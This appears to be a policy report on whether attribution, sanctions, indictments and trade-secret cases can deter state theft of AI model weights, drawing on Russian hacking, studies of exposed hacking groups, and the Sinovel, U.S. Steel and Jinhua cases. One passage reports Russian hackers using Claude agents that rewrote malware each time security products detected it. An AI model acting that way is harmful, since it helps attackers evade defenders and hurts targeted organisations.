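The penalties came the same day. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) lists the expulsion of ten Russian officials, sanctions on six technology companies that supported Russian intelligence, and a ban on American banks buying new bonds from Russia's central bank, finance ministry or sovereign wealth fund. The package also responded to election interference and other grievances, so the SVR could not tell how much of it was punishment for SolarWinds. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Biden Administration Announces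 Expansion of Sanctions Against Russia* (2021), called the new measures a "modest expansion" of existing sanctions.

### The return to Microsoft

Mandia had told the senators that the hackers were "going to come back", according to *After Russian cyberattack, looking for answers and debating retaliation* (2021). Six weeks after the sanctions, Microsoft reported that the same group was sending malicious emails disguised as messages from the American government's aid agency.

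In November 2023 the group, which Microsoft now called Midnight Blizzard, attacked Microsoft itself. It tried common passwords on many accounts until it got into one on an old test system. From there it reached the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft (2024) found that the hackers were at first looking for what the company knew about them. The SVR evidently cared about attribution, if only to learn which of its methods defenders could recognise.

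Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and soon disclosed it, saying that it had no evidence of access to source code or AI systems. By March it had to revise part of that statement, having found that the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to reach some source code repositories and internal systems (reposted in Dissent, 2024, *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard*). An AI developer that announced early that its weights were safe might have to make a similar correction.

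Microsoft's disclosure did not make the hackers more cautious. *ED 24-02*, an emergency order from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), cites Microsoft's finding that some parts of the campaign, such as the password attacks, grew as much as tenfold in February from an already high level in January. The hackers had lost their hidden access, so they may have had less reason to stay quiet and more reason to use the stolen passwords before the owners changed them.

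### Why governments tolerate espionage

Punishing the SVR was awkward because every government with the means spies on others. In 2015, when Chinese hackers stole the personnel records of millions of American officials, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that one almost had to salute them. He added that American agencies would not have hesitated given the same chance. Discussing SolarWinds in December 2020, Jack Goldsmith similarly noted that the United States breaks into foreign government networks on a large scale.

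Some spying is also useful to both sides, because a government is less likely to start a war by mistake if it can see that its rival is not preparing for one. No treaty bans espionage in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by international lawyers, concluded that cyber espionage does not in itself break international law, although the way a state carries it out might.

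Even some advocates of punishment distinguish between espionage and sabotage. In The Hill's *DOJ indictment of Russian hackers shows attribution is possible*, Andrea Little Limbago of the security company Endgame argued that charges could deter hackers if governments combined them with other measures. But she also suggested that some espionage may be acceptable, unlike attacks on critical infrastructure.

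This tolerance makes a threat to punish spying less credible. The SVR knows that Washington wants to keep spying on Moscow, so it may doubt that Washington would severely punish Russia for doing the same. Allies that were outraged by NotPetya may see no reason to sacrifice trade over stolen email. Russia can also easily match retaliation, as it did when it answered the expulsions of April 2021 by expelling ten American diplomats.

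The White House objected to how the SVR had spied rather than to espionage itself. It stressed that the hackers could have disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems, and that private companies had to pay for the cleanup. The SVR could therefore comply by breaking into fewer networks, without giving up espionage. But the distinction is hard to enforce. The SVR had spied on far fewer organisations than its access allowed, and an intelligence service can always claim that it would never have used the rest of that access.

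### Changed methods and unchanged aims

The clearest evidence that exposure changed the SVR's methods comes from its spying on Covid-19 vaccine research. In July 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada published details of WellMess and WellMail, two programs the SVR was using against vaccine developers. *Further TTPs associated with SVR cyber actors* (2021), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that the hackers responded by installing Sliver, a publicly available tool for testing a network's defences. They probably did so to keep access to victims they had already infected. Nextgov's *US, UK Agencies Warn Russian Hackers Are Adapting Based on Government Advisories* (2021) shows that the change followed the July 2020 advisory, not the April 2021 sanctions.

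Throughout those months the SVR was also inside the networks of SolarWinds customers, in an operation that defenders had missed and no advisory had mentioned. Exposure forced the SVR to adapt in the operation defenders knew about but had no visible effect on the SolarWinds operation.

In February 2024 CISA (2024) and its partners warned that the SVR had adapted its techniques to break into cloud systems, where many organisations now keep their data. The GRU may also have adapted its techniques. The intruders at the Ukrainian grain company controlled one of their programs through Yggdrasil, an experimental network with no central coordinator, which made their server harder to find. But ESET could not tell whether the GRU ran that program or whether it belonged to a separate group that had broken in first and handed over its access.

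| Exposure or penalty | Later activity | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016: sanctions on the GRU over the US election | Leak of French campaign emails | 4 months |
| February 2018: attribution of NotPetya to the GRU | Attempt to enter the British Foreign Office's network | 1 month |
| April 2021: sanctions over SolarWinds | SVR emails posing as an American aid agency | 6 weeks |
| January 2024: Microsoft's disclosure | Up to ten times as many SVR password attacks | 1 month |

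The short gaps make it hard to argue that either service stopped for long. They are weaker evidence of the services' intentions, because a service may finish operations it has already prepared. Activity over longer periods is better evidence, and the SVR was still attacking governments and defence companies five years after SolarWinds. Anthropic, an American AI developer, reported in September 2026 that hackers it linked to Midnight Blizzard had used its Claude models to target more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. According to Kravchenko's *Anthropic exposed Russian cyberspies who used its AI to attack Ukraine*, the campaign ran from December 2025 to August 2026.

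That campaign also suggests that exposure may hurt hackers less in future if they can easily replace tools that have been publicly described. According to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*, the hackers' AI agents checked whether security products recognised their malware and rewrote it each time it was detected.

Governments have had more success when they removed the hackers' access themselves. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* describes an operation in March 2022 that ended the GRU's control of thousands of infected network devices. The GRU later found other devices to use. From at least 2024, its Unit 26165, which American prosecutors had charged over the 2016 election, hijacked home and office routers to steal passwords and emails. In April 2026 the FBI reset the hijacked routers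 in the United States. The department's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* quotes the FBI's cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, as saying that "sounding the alarm wasn't enough". These operations denied the GRU access without needing to deter it, though the hackers can undo them.

### Attacks that may never have happened

Defenders of attribution can reply that all this evidence comes from operations that went ahead. If a Russian general rejected a plan because he feared exposure, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

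Suppose an intelligence service plans 20 operations a year and its victims detect half, so outsiders count ten. If fear of exposure stops five operations, the count falls to seven or eight. It would fall by the same amount if the service carried out all 20 but hid them better, so that victims detected only three in eight. If a war doubled the number of planned operations to 40, fear stopped a quarter of them, and victims still detected half of the rest, outsiders would count 15. The count would rise even though deterrence was preventing ten operations a year.

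Such counts can make undiscovered activity look like restraint, as happened in 2016. Obama said he had privately told Vladimir Putin in September to stop, and that his officials saw no further tampering with the election process. But the July 2018 indictment alleged that GRU officers examined the election websites of several American counties that October, and that Kovalev sent malicious emails to Florida election officials shortly before the vote.

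The 2020 election is better evidence that attribution can deter. American intelligence agencies reported in March 2021 that, unlike in 2016, they had seen no persistent Russian attempts to get into election infrastructure. Prosecutors had charged the GRU officers before the election, and Baram notes that they unsealed the October 2020 indictment two weeks before the vote, which could have served as a warning. But election officials had also improved their defences since 2016, and Russia still tried to influence voters by other means.

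Russia also seems to have been more careful with destructive attacks outside Ukraine. No later attack has been as damaging as NotPetya, and most of the GRU's known destructive attacks since 2022 have hit Ukrainian targets, while its operations in NATO countries have mainly gathered intelligence. If punishment deters, it would produce this pattern, because NATO governments would be more likely to punish Russia for a blackout than for espionage. Attribution may have contributed, since the GRU could no longer count on disguising its role.

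But sanctions and indictments are probably not the main reason. A destructive attack on a NATO member risks a military response. The GRU also had reason to avoid malware that spreads widely, because its BadRabbit program had hit Russia's central bank and Russian news organisations in 2017. And the war kept its hackers busy in Ukraine.

The restraint has also been incomplete. In December 2025 hackers attacked Poland's energy grid. The attack failed, but the UK government said it could have cut off power to 500,000 people in winter. Britain and the EU blamed the FSB's Centre 16, while Thrive, an IT services company, blamed the GRU's Unit 74455. The disagreement affects which officers to sanction, but not whether to hold Moscow responsible. If the official attribution is right, the GRU's record alone would overstate Russian restraint.

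### Espionage or commercial theft

How harshly a government could punish weight theft would depend partly on which of these precedents the theft resembled. If the SVR copied a model to translate intercepted messages or search for software flaws, the theft would look much like SolarWinds, in which its hackers took source code and security tools, assets similar to model weights. The victim's government could then justify expulsions, charges and sanctions on the contractors involved, but it would struggle to justify much more for something its own agencies might do.

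A victim government could try to argue that the danger made the theft more than ordinary spying, as the White House did about Russian hacking in 2021. The argument is stronger for a model that can find and exploit software flaws than for stolen email, because the model would give the thief a means of attack as well as information. But intelligence services also steal weapon designs, and governments have generally treated that as espionage.

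If a Russian company used a stolen model in a product, the theft would fall under a stricter rule. In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, including Russia, endorsed the rule against commercial theft that Obama and Xi had agreed two months earlier. The victim's government could cite that promise and penalize the company. However, sanctions have already cut many Russian firms off from Western markets, so the threat of sanctions would be weaker than it was against Chinese exporters in 2015.

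The two purposes can also overlap. In the 2026 campaign against Ukraine, the hackers stole a company's software kit for a drone's computer vision system and spent several days working out its design and suppliers. Their intelligence service might have wanted to counter the drone, copy it or pass the design to a Russian manufacturer, and the theft would look the same in each case.

A developer that discovered its weights had been stolen would face the same uncertainty, because the rule on commercial theft depends on how the thief intends to use them. If a product using the weights appeared months later, the government might then have grounds for commercial sanctions. If the SVR kept the model to itself, the likely response would be similar to the April 2021 package, after which the SVR broke into Microsoft.

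## What studies of many attributions find

SolarWinds and the other famous cases may not be typical, so several researchers have compared larger numbers of accusations to see whether exposed hackers stop, change their methods or carry on. As with the Russian services, outsiders can rarely tell whether a group that disappears has stopped or only learned to hide better.

### Whether exposed groups stop

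Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), by nine postgraduate students, compares eight hacking groups. Seven had links to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and the eighth was a criminal gang. The students used public sources to build a timeline of each group's activity and of the reports, leaks and charges that exposed it. They then checked their findings by interviewing specialists in industry, government and universities.

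| Group | Exposure | What the students found |
|---|---|---|
| APT1 (China) | Mandiant's report, 2013; charges, 2014 | Paused for over a month after the report and took 153 days to return to normal; no recognisable activity after the charges |
| APT10 (China) | Company reports, 2013 and 2017; charges, 2018 | Paused for several months, then for eight to ten weeks; disappeared after the charges |
| APT28 (Russia) | Charges, 2018 | Paused for about three months |
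| APT29 (Russia) | Many company reports | No visible effect |
| APT33 (Iran) | Several company reports | Pauses did not match the dates of the reports |
| APT34 (Iran) | More than 25 reports; a leak of its own files | Paused for eight to ten weeks after the leak |
| APT38 (North Korea) | Several reports; charges, 2018 | Carried on with the same tools |
| Cobalt (criminal) | Many company reports | No effect, because the reports came out after its operations had ended |

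The students concluded that exposure had failed to deter hackers but had often caused them delay and extra work. They made a partial exception for APT1 and APT10, although they suspected that both groups' members had moved to other teams. The APT10 exception has not held up, since Symantec later linked the group to campaigns that ran until February 2022. As for APT1, Mandiant saw it at work again within five weeks of reporting on it, and in March 2014 another company caught it using internet domains that researchers had already exposed. Some accounts exaggerate the group's reaction to Mandiant's report, such as Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*, which says that it immediately shut down.

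A deeper problem with the method is that researchers recognise a group largely by its tools and servers. If exposure makes the group replace them, it will seem to vanish just when researchers are looking for an effect. Many analysts thought the Russian group APT29 had gone quiet until October 2019, when the security company ESET reported that it had been active all along with new tools.

The students suggested that China's groups reacted more strongly because Beijing cares about its reputation. They also noticed that reports disrupted groups less after about 2014, when many groups began developing new tools continuously. Both explanations are plausible, but the students considered seven factors that might make exposure more painful, and eight groups are too few to separate the factors' effects. The report was a student project and had not been peer-reviewed.

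### Whether hackers abandon exposed servers

Security companies sell lists of "indicators of compromise" (IOCs), traces such as an attacker's internet address or the digital signature of a malicious file. American officials have argued that publishing such details forces hackers to find new servers and write new tools. If so, hackers should abandon a server soon after its address appears on a list. Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues tested this in *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (2025).

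The researchers used lists of indicators from two leading suppliers. A partner organisation searched for these indicators in records from several government networks, covering almost a year up to September 2024. The records began before each indicator's publication, so the researchers could compare the 50 days before publication with the 50 days after.

Of the 248,261 indicators found in the traffic, 81 per cent appeared only before publication, so the hackers had apparently moved on by the time customers received the warning. For the supplier that provided nearly all the matches, activity peaked about 30 days before publication. A developer that relied on this supplier would therefore need at least a month of network records to find out whether the same hackers had visited, but Aldermoor, in the invented case, kept only fourteen days.

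In a simple comparison, an indicator was about 16 percentage points less likely to appear on a given day after publication than before it. When Bouwman and colleagues accounted for lasting differences between indicators and for trends over the calendar year, the drop shrank to 3.2 points. Publication may not have caused even that drop, because activity was already falling when the indicators were published.

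Publication may come too late to affect hackers. Bouwman and colleagues also suggest that hackers may have learned to expect exposure and now discard their servers early, much as spammers did when email companies began to block them. This would burden hackers, but comparing the weeks before and after publication could not detect it. The burden is probably small, since servers are cheap to replace.

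Bouwman and colleagues could not verify whether each match was a real attack, and they could link only 16 of the matched indicators to espionage. The lists also went to paying customers, and appearing on one is very different from a government being publicly accused. The researchers had wanted to study indicators published by the US government, but there were too few. Their results therefore apply to technical warnings and provide little evidence on whether naming a state deters it.

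### Which hackers criminal charges might deter

Few of the people named in criminal charges ever stand trial. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) covers 24 American cases against 93 foreigners in which prosecutors alleged, or the researchers had reason to suspect, that a state was responsible for hacking or an online influence campaign. Police had arrested 6 per cent of the 93.

Charges are also fairly rare. Machtiger (2022), in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, compares fifteen indictments of state-affiliated hackers with a database of 155 suspected state operations that affected American targets between 2005 and 2020. These figures give only a rough idea of the chance of being charged, because some indictments cover several operations and the database contains only discovered operations. Still, a state hacker in those years could reasonably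 have expected to escape both charges and arrest.

In her doctoral dissertation, *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, Nguyen (2022) argues that criminal charges can deter even when a trial is unlikely. She calls the charges "bare indictments" if the accused comes from a country with no extradition treaty with the United States. She theorizes that charges deter by publicly labelling someone a criminal, which causes practical, emotional and social harm. A hacker or government that seeks status loses some of it. For someone who hacks for the thrill, the practical trouble may outweigh the fun. Someone who hacks for money can ignore the label as long as the money keeps coming.

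To test this, Nguyen compiled a dataset of American hacking charges against people from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. She inferred the hackers' motives from their behaviour and other public information, then used case studies to examine whether the attacks continued. She finds that the 2014 charges against Chinese army officers helped deter status-seeking theft, while North Korea's profit-seeking hackers continued their attacks. Her example of thrill-seekers is the two Iranians charged over the SamSam attacks, which stopped after the indictment became public.

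The result depends heavily on how Nguyen classifies motives. She treats the Chinese army's thefts as status-seeking because Beijing regards scientific and business development as marks of prestige. But the stolen designs were also valuable to Chinese companies. Had she classified the motive as profit, her main success would have counted against the theory. Another researcher might well have classified SamSam as profit-seeking too, since it was ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

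She also explains cases that do not seem to fit her theory. She argues that Chinese hackers later shifted from seeking status to seeking profit, and that charges failed to deter status-seeking Iranians because the United States had imposed economic sanctions too early, leaving the hackers with nothing more to fear. Either explanation may be right, but together they leave few outcomes that could prove the theory wrong. The fall in Chinese intrusions also has several possible causes besides the charges, as the disagreement over FireEye's figures showed.

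If Nguyen is right, charges alone would do little to stop a broker who plans to sell stolen weights. They might matter more to a government that wants the world to admire its AI industry, because an indictment could show that a celebrated model was stolen. An intelligence service that wants a model for its own analysts does not fit any of her three motives well.

Machtiger focuses more on what other governments can learn about American rules from the indictments. He sorts them by the hackers' status, the goal of the operation, the target and the crimes charged. The goals range from ordinary espionage and commercial theft to election interference and tracking a government's opponents. He argues that the United States should choose more deliberately which combinations of hacker, goal and target to charge if it wants charges to show which conduct is unacceptable. Outside hacking, American prosecutors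 have tended not to charge foreign officials for accepted practices, such as spying by declared embassy staff. Swedish prosecutors went further and declined to charge GRU hackers because the hackers had acted for the Russian state.

By this reasoning, charging hackers for ordinary espionage may blur the rule against commercial theft, which an American government would probably want to invoke over stolen weights. However, indictments contain only what prosecutors chose to allege, so Machtiger's method can show what the United States punishes but not how foreign governments respond.

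### Public support for retaliation

The formal models show that a government's willingness to punish depends on its own confidence in the evidence, but elected leaders may also worry about what voters will support. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) asked members of the public whether they supported retaliation for imaginary attacks. The attacks varied in whether they were physical or digital, how much damage they did, how certain officials were about the attacker and how long attribution took.

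Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the damage. It fell when attribution was uncertain or slow, for both cyberattacks and covert physical attacks. This may help explain why people in earlier surveys were less willing to retaliate against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with the same effects. A fingerprint match could therefore raise support by making people more certain who had the stolen model, but could also lower it if the match came many months after the theft.

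Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and Public Opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans about economic, diplomatic and military responses to different attacks. Respondents again supported retaliation less when attribution was less certain, but the size of the effect depended on the suspect and on the respondent's political party. Doubt about the evidence reduced support more when the suspect was an ally. The same fingerprint evidence might therefore satisfy the public if it pointed to a rival but not to an ally.

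Party loyalty can also affect whether people believe an accusation. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* tested how Americans judged attribution claims endorsed by politicians, intelligence agencies or independent organisations. It found that opinion was polarised, especially about the threat from Russia.

An attacker may also keep denying an attack when everyone knows it was responsible. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, distinguish this kind of deniability from real uncertainty. They gave cadets at the US Military Academy scenarios in which a state attacked openly or used deniable means, such as a cyberattack or an armed group acting on its behalf. The cadets were more inclined to escalate after a deniable attack, but they preferred milder responses. Uncertainty reduced support in the 2023 survey, but a deniable attack need not leave any real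 doubt about the attacker, so the two findings can both hold. If officials think like the cadets, a state that steals weights through a contractor cannot count on escaping punishment, though the punishment may be milder.

One weakness of all these experiments is that participants don't have to live with the consequences of retaliating. A respondent who favours sanctions on China does not lose access to rare earths as a result. Opinion may also differ when the attack is real. After SolarWinds, a survey described in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* found the American public highly sceptical of retaliation, despite calls for it from both parties. The public might care even less about weight theft, since it would cause no immediate casualties and few voters would know what had been lost.

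### The argument for constant disruption

The American scholars Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett reject much of the debate about how to make threats more convincing. They argue that interconnected networks keep states in constant contact in cyberspace, where they compete continuously without crossing into armed conflict. Threatening to punish the next intrusion makes little sense when it is already under way. They recommend "persistent engagement", a strategy of continually disrupting opponents' operations.

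The US Department of Defense adopted the idea in 2018. According to Columbia SIPA, the strategy aims to stop hostile activity at its source and to warn companies and other governments about it. The department's Cyber Command therefore works inside adversaries' networks and has uploaded samples of their malicious software to VirusTotal, a public website for checking suspicious files. Under the theory, the competition continues despite such actions, but states work out its limits through what they do and how others respond, a process scholars call tacit bargaining.

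The pauses in the students' table fit this view fairly well, since disruption had some effect and the hackers usually returned. But persistent engagement is also meant to have lasting effects. In Jason Healey's reconstruction, which Bouwman and colleagues summarise, repeated disruption should first weaken adversaries' ability to attack and eventually their willingness. The students' report gives little support for this, as every group that kept working became more capable over time. Bouwman and colleagues also cite critics who think the strategy is popular partly because of competition for budgets and a lack of better options.

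Hinck and Maurer apply the same approach to criminal charges and call this "persistent enforcement". Charges can help the police seize hackers' domains and online accounts, and an indictment that describes the hackers' methods helps other potential victims look for them. On this view, a case can be worth bringing even if nobody goes to prison. But prosecutors need evidence they can present in court, and they may not have it in time to disrupt the hacking.

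Those who still defend deterrence generally say that it works only in some cases. Lindsay argues that it works for high-value targets but not for low-value ones. If so, frequent minor intrusions are weak evidence against deterrence, because governments rarely make serious threats over them. The limited number of destructive Russian attacks outside Ukraine also fits this selective view, although Russia had other reasons for restraint. Nguyen likewise expects charges to deter only hackers with certain motives.

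A government could combine the two approaches by disrupting routine intrusions and reserving its heaviest threats for a few acts. Weight theft might be one of them, but for the threat to work, foreign governments would have to believe that Washington saw weight theft as different from the SVR's thefts of source code and security tools, which did not provoke a severe response.

Disruption is also difficult to use against weight theft, because it has to come before the copying is finished. If Cyber Command had been watching the intruder's server, it could have warned Aldermoor on the tenth night, when only a quarter of the file could have left, but a warning on the fortieth night would have been too late.

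### Other reasons to accuse a state publicly

Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that governments should judge an accusation by the goal they set for it, which may not be deterrence. They offer a framework for deciding whether to accuse a state publicly and illustrate it with the Dutch exposure of the GRU officers in The Hague, but they do not test whether accusations work. They also warn that more public attribution is not always better.

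One goal is to build a coalition. To make a joint accusation, governments usually have to share sensitive information and agree on the threat, which can prepare them for stronger action later. The European Union's procedure for responding to cyberattacks relies on collective attribution leading to a collective response. Chatham House, a British think tank, says the EU has underused the procedure because member states find it hard to agree.

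An accusation can also clarify the law, because a rule against some kind of hacking means little if governments never say when someone has broken it. Egloff and Smeets think espionage is a poor place to start establishing such rules, since most states practise it. A government that wanted to establish a rule against weight theft would therefore do better to begin by accusing a company that sells a stolen model than a spy agency that uses one.

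Warning other potential victims is a more immediate benefit. A warning hurts the hackers most when it reveals expensive tools they built themselves, and hardly at all when they used software anyone can download. An agency may even reveal the techniques it finds hardest to observe, in the hope of pushing the hackers towards others it can see more easily. But the hackers may notice they are being watched and change their methods, which may also ruin an ally's surveillance of the same group.

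Attribution may also help governments impose sanctions. Columbia SIPA points out that sanctions, unlike a statement of blame, must meet legal standards and rest on credible evidence. A public account of an intrusion can help explain to banks and allied governments why they should cut off a particular company.

Finally, governments and companies may have their own reasons for accusing a state. Intelligence agencies can use a successful attribution to defend their budgets. In March 2016 the United States charged a group of Iranians with flooding American banks' websites with traffic. Hinck and Maurer write that it did so largely because the banks had demanded some public response. They add that blaming a state can help a company avoid hard questions about its own security. An AI developer whose weights had been stolen would have the same motive, so outsiders would have good reason to want evidence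 beyond the developer's word about who took them.

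## Trade-secret cases that turned on finding stolen material in a product

Companies that lose trade secrets have sometimes looked for evidence in another firm's products. Stolen software from AMSC, an American wind-power company, turned up in a customer's turbines. U.S. Steel believed that a Chinese competitor had made a new steel from stolen research but could not prove it. Prosecutors traced files from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, to a company in Taiwan, but failed to prove that the Taiwanese company's Chinese partner had stolen anything. These cases are the closest precedents for finding a stolen AI model in commercial use, because each depended on showing that a firm had used the secret, regardless of who first took it.

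### AMSC's software in Sinovel's turbines

AMSC wrote software that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. In early 2011 Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker, had contracts to buy more than $800 million of products and services from AMSC. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, two Sinovel employees persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, who ran an engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join Sinovel and bring AMSC's source code. On 7 March he secretly downloaded it from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria.

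Sinovel then commissioned several turbines in Massachusetts and installed software built from the stolen code. This put evidence in the United States, and the American companies that had built the turbines helped the investigators. The software showed that Sinovel had AMSC's secrets, and the recruitment of Karabasevic tied the company to the theft. Sinovel therefore could not argue, as Tessaly did in the invented case, that it had bought the goods in good faith. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the Chinese government was involved, because they had not accused it.

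US prosecutors charged Sinovel, two of its employees and Karabasevic in June 2013. The three individuals lived in China and Serbia, and only the company stood trial. In January 2018 a jury convicted it of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud.

The judge put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million but could fine Sinovel only $1.5 million, the legal maximum. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million and other victims $850,000. The total of just under $60 million was less than 11 per cent of AMSC's loss. Caixin Global's *Sinovel to Pay More Than $50 Million in Trade-Secrets Case* (2018) reports that AMSC's share was to go in renminbi to its Suzhou subsidiary, so the money did not have to leave China. Sinovel may have had little left in America for a court to seize. Prosecutors said in a court filing, quoted in BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade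 Secrets Case*, that to avoid them it had "fled from the United States" in 2013, where it had been maintaining turbines.

AMSC survived, but the theft cost its shareholders over $1 billion, and nearly 700 people, more than half of the company's staff, lost their jobs. The conviction came nearly seven years after the download. If an AI developer had to wait that long for a conviction, the stolen model would have been obsolete for years by then.

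### The missing link in U.S. Steel's complaint

In April 2016 U.S. Steel complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports made with stolen trade secrets. In *USS Complaint Says Chinese Stole Secrets and Should be Banned*, the steel journalist Sandy Williams (2016) reports the company's claim that intruders took over a senior researcher's computer in January 2011, copied several gigabytes of data and used the machine to search the company's network for more. The files concerned dual-phase steel, which lets carmakers build lighter cars without making them weaker. They included the steel's chemistry and coating, the temperatures and times for heating and cooling it, and the layout of a planned production line.

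The intruders' malware sent the data to internet addresses that U.S. Steel linked to Chinese hackers. The company compared the attack with a 2010 intrusion for which a grand jury charged Chinese army officers in 2014. It alleged that the China Iron and Steel Association had passed the secrets to state-owned mills, including Baosteel.

The evidence that Baosteel had used the stolen files was mostly timing. U.S. Steel said it had needed more than ten years to develop its dual-phase steels. Baosteel could not produce them commercially when the hack happened, but it was selling its own by 2013. However, Chinese mills were already working on these steels in 2010, so Baosteel might have succeeded through its own research, or with only a little help from the files.

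Testing the steel could not easily show whether it was made with stolen trade secrets. A laboratory can measure a sample's chemistry but cannot determine the whole process that produced it, and two mills can reach the same strength by different processes. Software contains far more arbitrary detail, which another firm would be unlikely to reproduce by chance. Stolen weights would resemble AMSC's code in this respect, because a product using them would contain the stolen file or an altered copy of it.

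U.S. Steel thus had evidence that someone had broken into its network and taken data, and some evidence of who was responsible. It lacked proof that Baosteel had received the data and used it to make its steel. According to a trade-law newsletter from Taiwan's National Chengchi University (2017), this proof was hard to get because the Chinese government was not a party to the case and so faced no sanction for withholding information, the commission's timetable was tight, and most of the documents U.S. Steel obtained from Baosteel were in Chinese. The newsletter also notes that American companies had won earlier trade-secret cases against Chinese firms, but none of those cases involved acts of the Chinese government.

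U.S. Steel asked to withdraw the claim on 15 February 2017. It complained in *United States Steel Corporation Announces Action On Section 337 Case* (2017) that the corporate victim of a state-sponsored attack faces an "unbearable burden". It also wanted the government to commit its own resources, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. Steel withdraws trade secrets claim in 337 case against Chinese company*. American intelligence agencies might have been able to supply the missing evidence, but a company cannot order them to disclose what they know.

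U.S. Steel seems to have withdrawn the claim without a settlement. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Notice of Commission Decision Not to Review an Initial Determination* (2017) records the company's statement that the parties had no agreement, written or oral. U.S. Steel kept the right to bring the claim again, but by April 2018 its other two claims, over price-fixing and false labels of origin, had also ended without action against the Chinese producers.

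### Micron's files and the case against Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, suffered a much heavier penalty before any American court had tried the case against it. Jinhua was building a factory for DRAM, a common type of computer memory, and had an agreement to develop the technology with UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that had never made DRAM.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, UMC later admitted that it hired Stephen Chen, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, and that Ho and Wang brought Micron's confidential information with them. When UMC's IT department found some of it on Ho's computer, Chen approved two laptops disconnected from the company's network so that staff could use the files unnoticed. Wang used one file to adjust UMC's design rules for the new memory.

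When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide notes, storage drives and a laptop. The investigators recovered only one of the two off-network laptops, and someone reformatted the hard drive of the other. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* dates the search to February 2017, the same month Chen became president of Jinhua and took charge of its DRAM factory. Taiwanese prosecutors charged Ho and Wang later that year, according to airfreight.news' *Engineers found guilty of stealing Micron secrets for China*.

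Investigators found Micron's secrets on the computers and in the design work of UMC, Jinhua's supplier, not in a chip that Jinhua had sold. The evidence was therefore strongest against UMC.

An American grand jury indicted UMC and Jinhua in September 2018, but an indictment is only an accusation. On 30 October, the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to the foreign firms listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) required a licence to supply Jinhua with anything covered by American export rules, and made refusal the default.

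The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua)* (2018) describes the company as close to completing substantial production capacity. The restrictions were especially damaging at that stage because a chip factory needs specialised machines, spare parts and software. Losing American suppliers threatened Jinhua's plans to produce DRAM at all, whereas Sinovel's fine had been a small expense. But the announcement came before the restrictions could have had any effect, so it shows what the U.S. government intended, not how much production Jinhua lost.

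The department could list a firm without proving theft. A committee of officials needed only a majority vote and "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the firm posed a significant risk to American security or foreign policy. In its announcement, the department referred to "likely U.S.-origin technology" but did not say that Jinhua had stolen it. It said it was concerned that the new factory would threaten American companies that supplied memory chips for military systems.

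UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020. It paid a $60 million fine, then the second largest in an American criminal trade-secret case, and promised to help prosecutors in their case against Jinhua. The Justice Department announced that UMC had stolen Micron's trade secrets, but the plea was narrower. UMC (2020) stressed that it had admitted one count of receiving and possessing a single stolen secret, and that prosecutors had dropped the charges of conspiracy and economic espionage.

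Jinhua went to trial before a judge without a jury and won on 27 February 2024, more than five years after the export restrictions, according to Reuters' *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations* (2024). Judge Maxine Chesney ruled that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. UMC's plea had established that UMC held a stolen secret, but it could not by itself establish what Jinhua had received or known.

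The acquittal doesn't prove that the Commerce Department was wrong, because prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while the committee needed only reasonable cause to believe there was a risk. But if Jinhua was innocent, the United States had tried to stop its production over a theft that someone else committed. The verdict did not automatically lift the restrictions, because the committee must vote unanimously to take a firm off the list.

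This gives firms less reason to believe they will avoid punishment if they don't steal. A Chinese chip executive could reasonably read the announcement as a warning not to compete with American memory makers, even without stolen technology.

### Punishing the firm that benefits

In all these cases, the person or agency that took the secret was hard to punish. Proof of use can make it possible to punish the user instead, which is often a company that is easier to punish because it needs something from abroad.

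| Firm | What it had at stake abroad | Evidence that it had or used the secret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinovel | Turbines and maintenance work in the United States | Stolen code in its turbines | Conviction; about $60 million in fine and compensation |
| Baosteel | American customers | A new product two years after the hack | Claim withdrawn |
| UMC | Shares traded in New York | Micron's secrets on its computers | Guilty plea; $60 million fine |
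| Jinhua | American suppliers | Its agreement with UMC and its hiring of Chen | Export restrictions, then acquittal |

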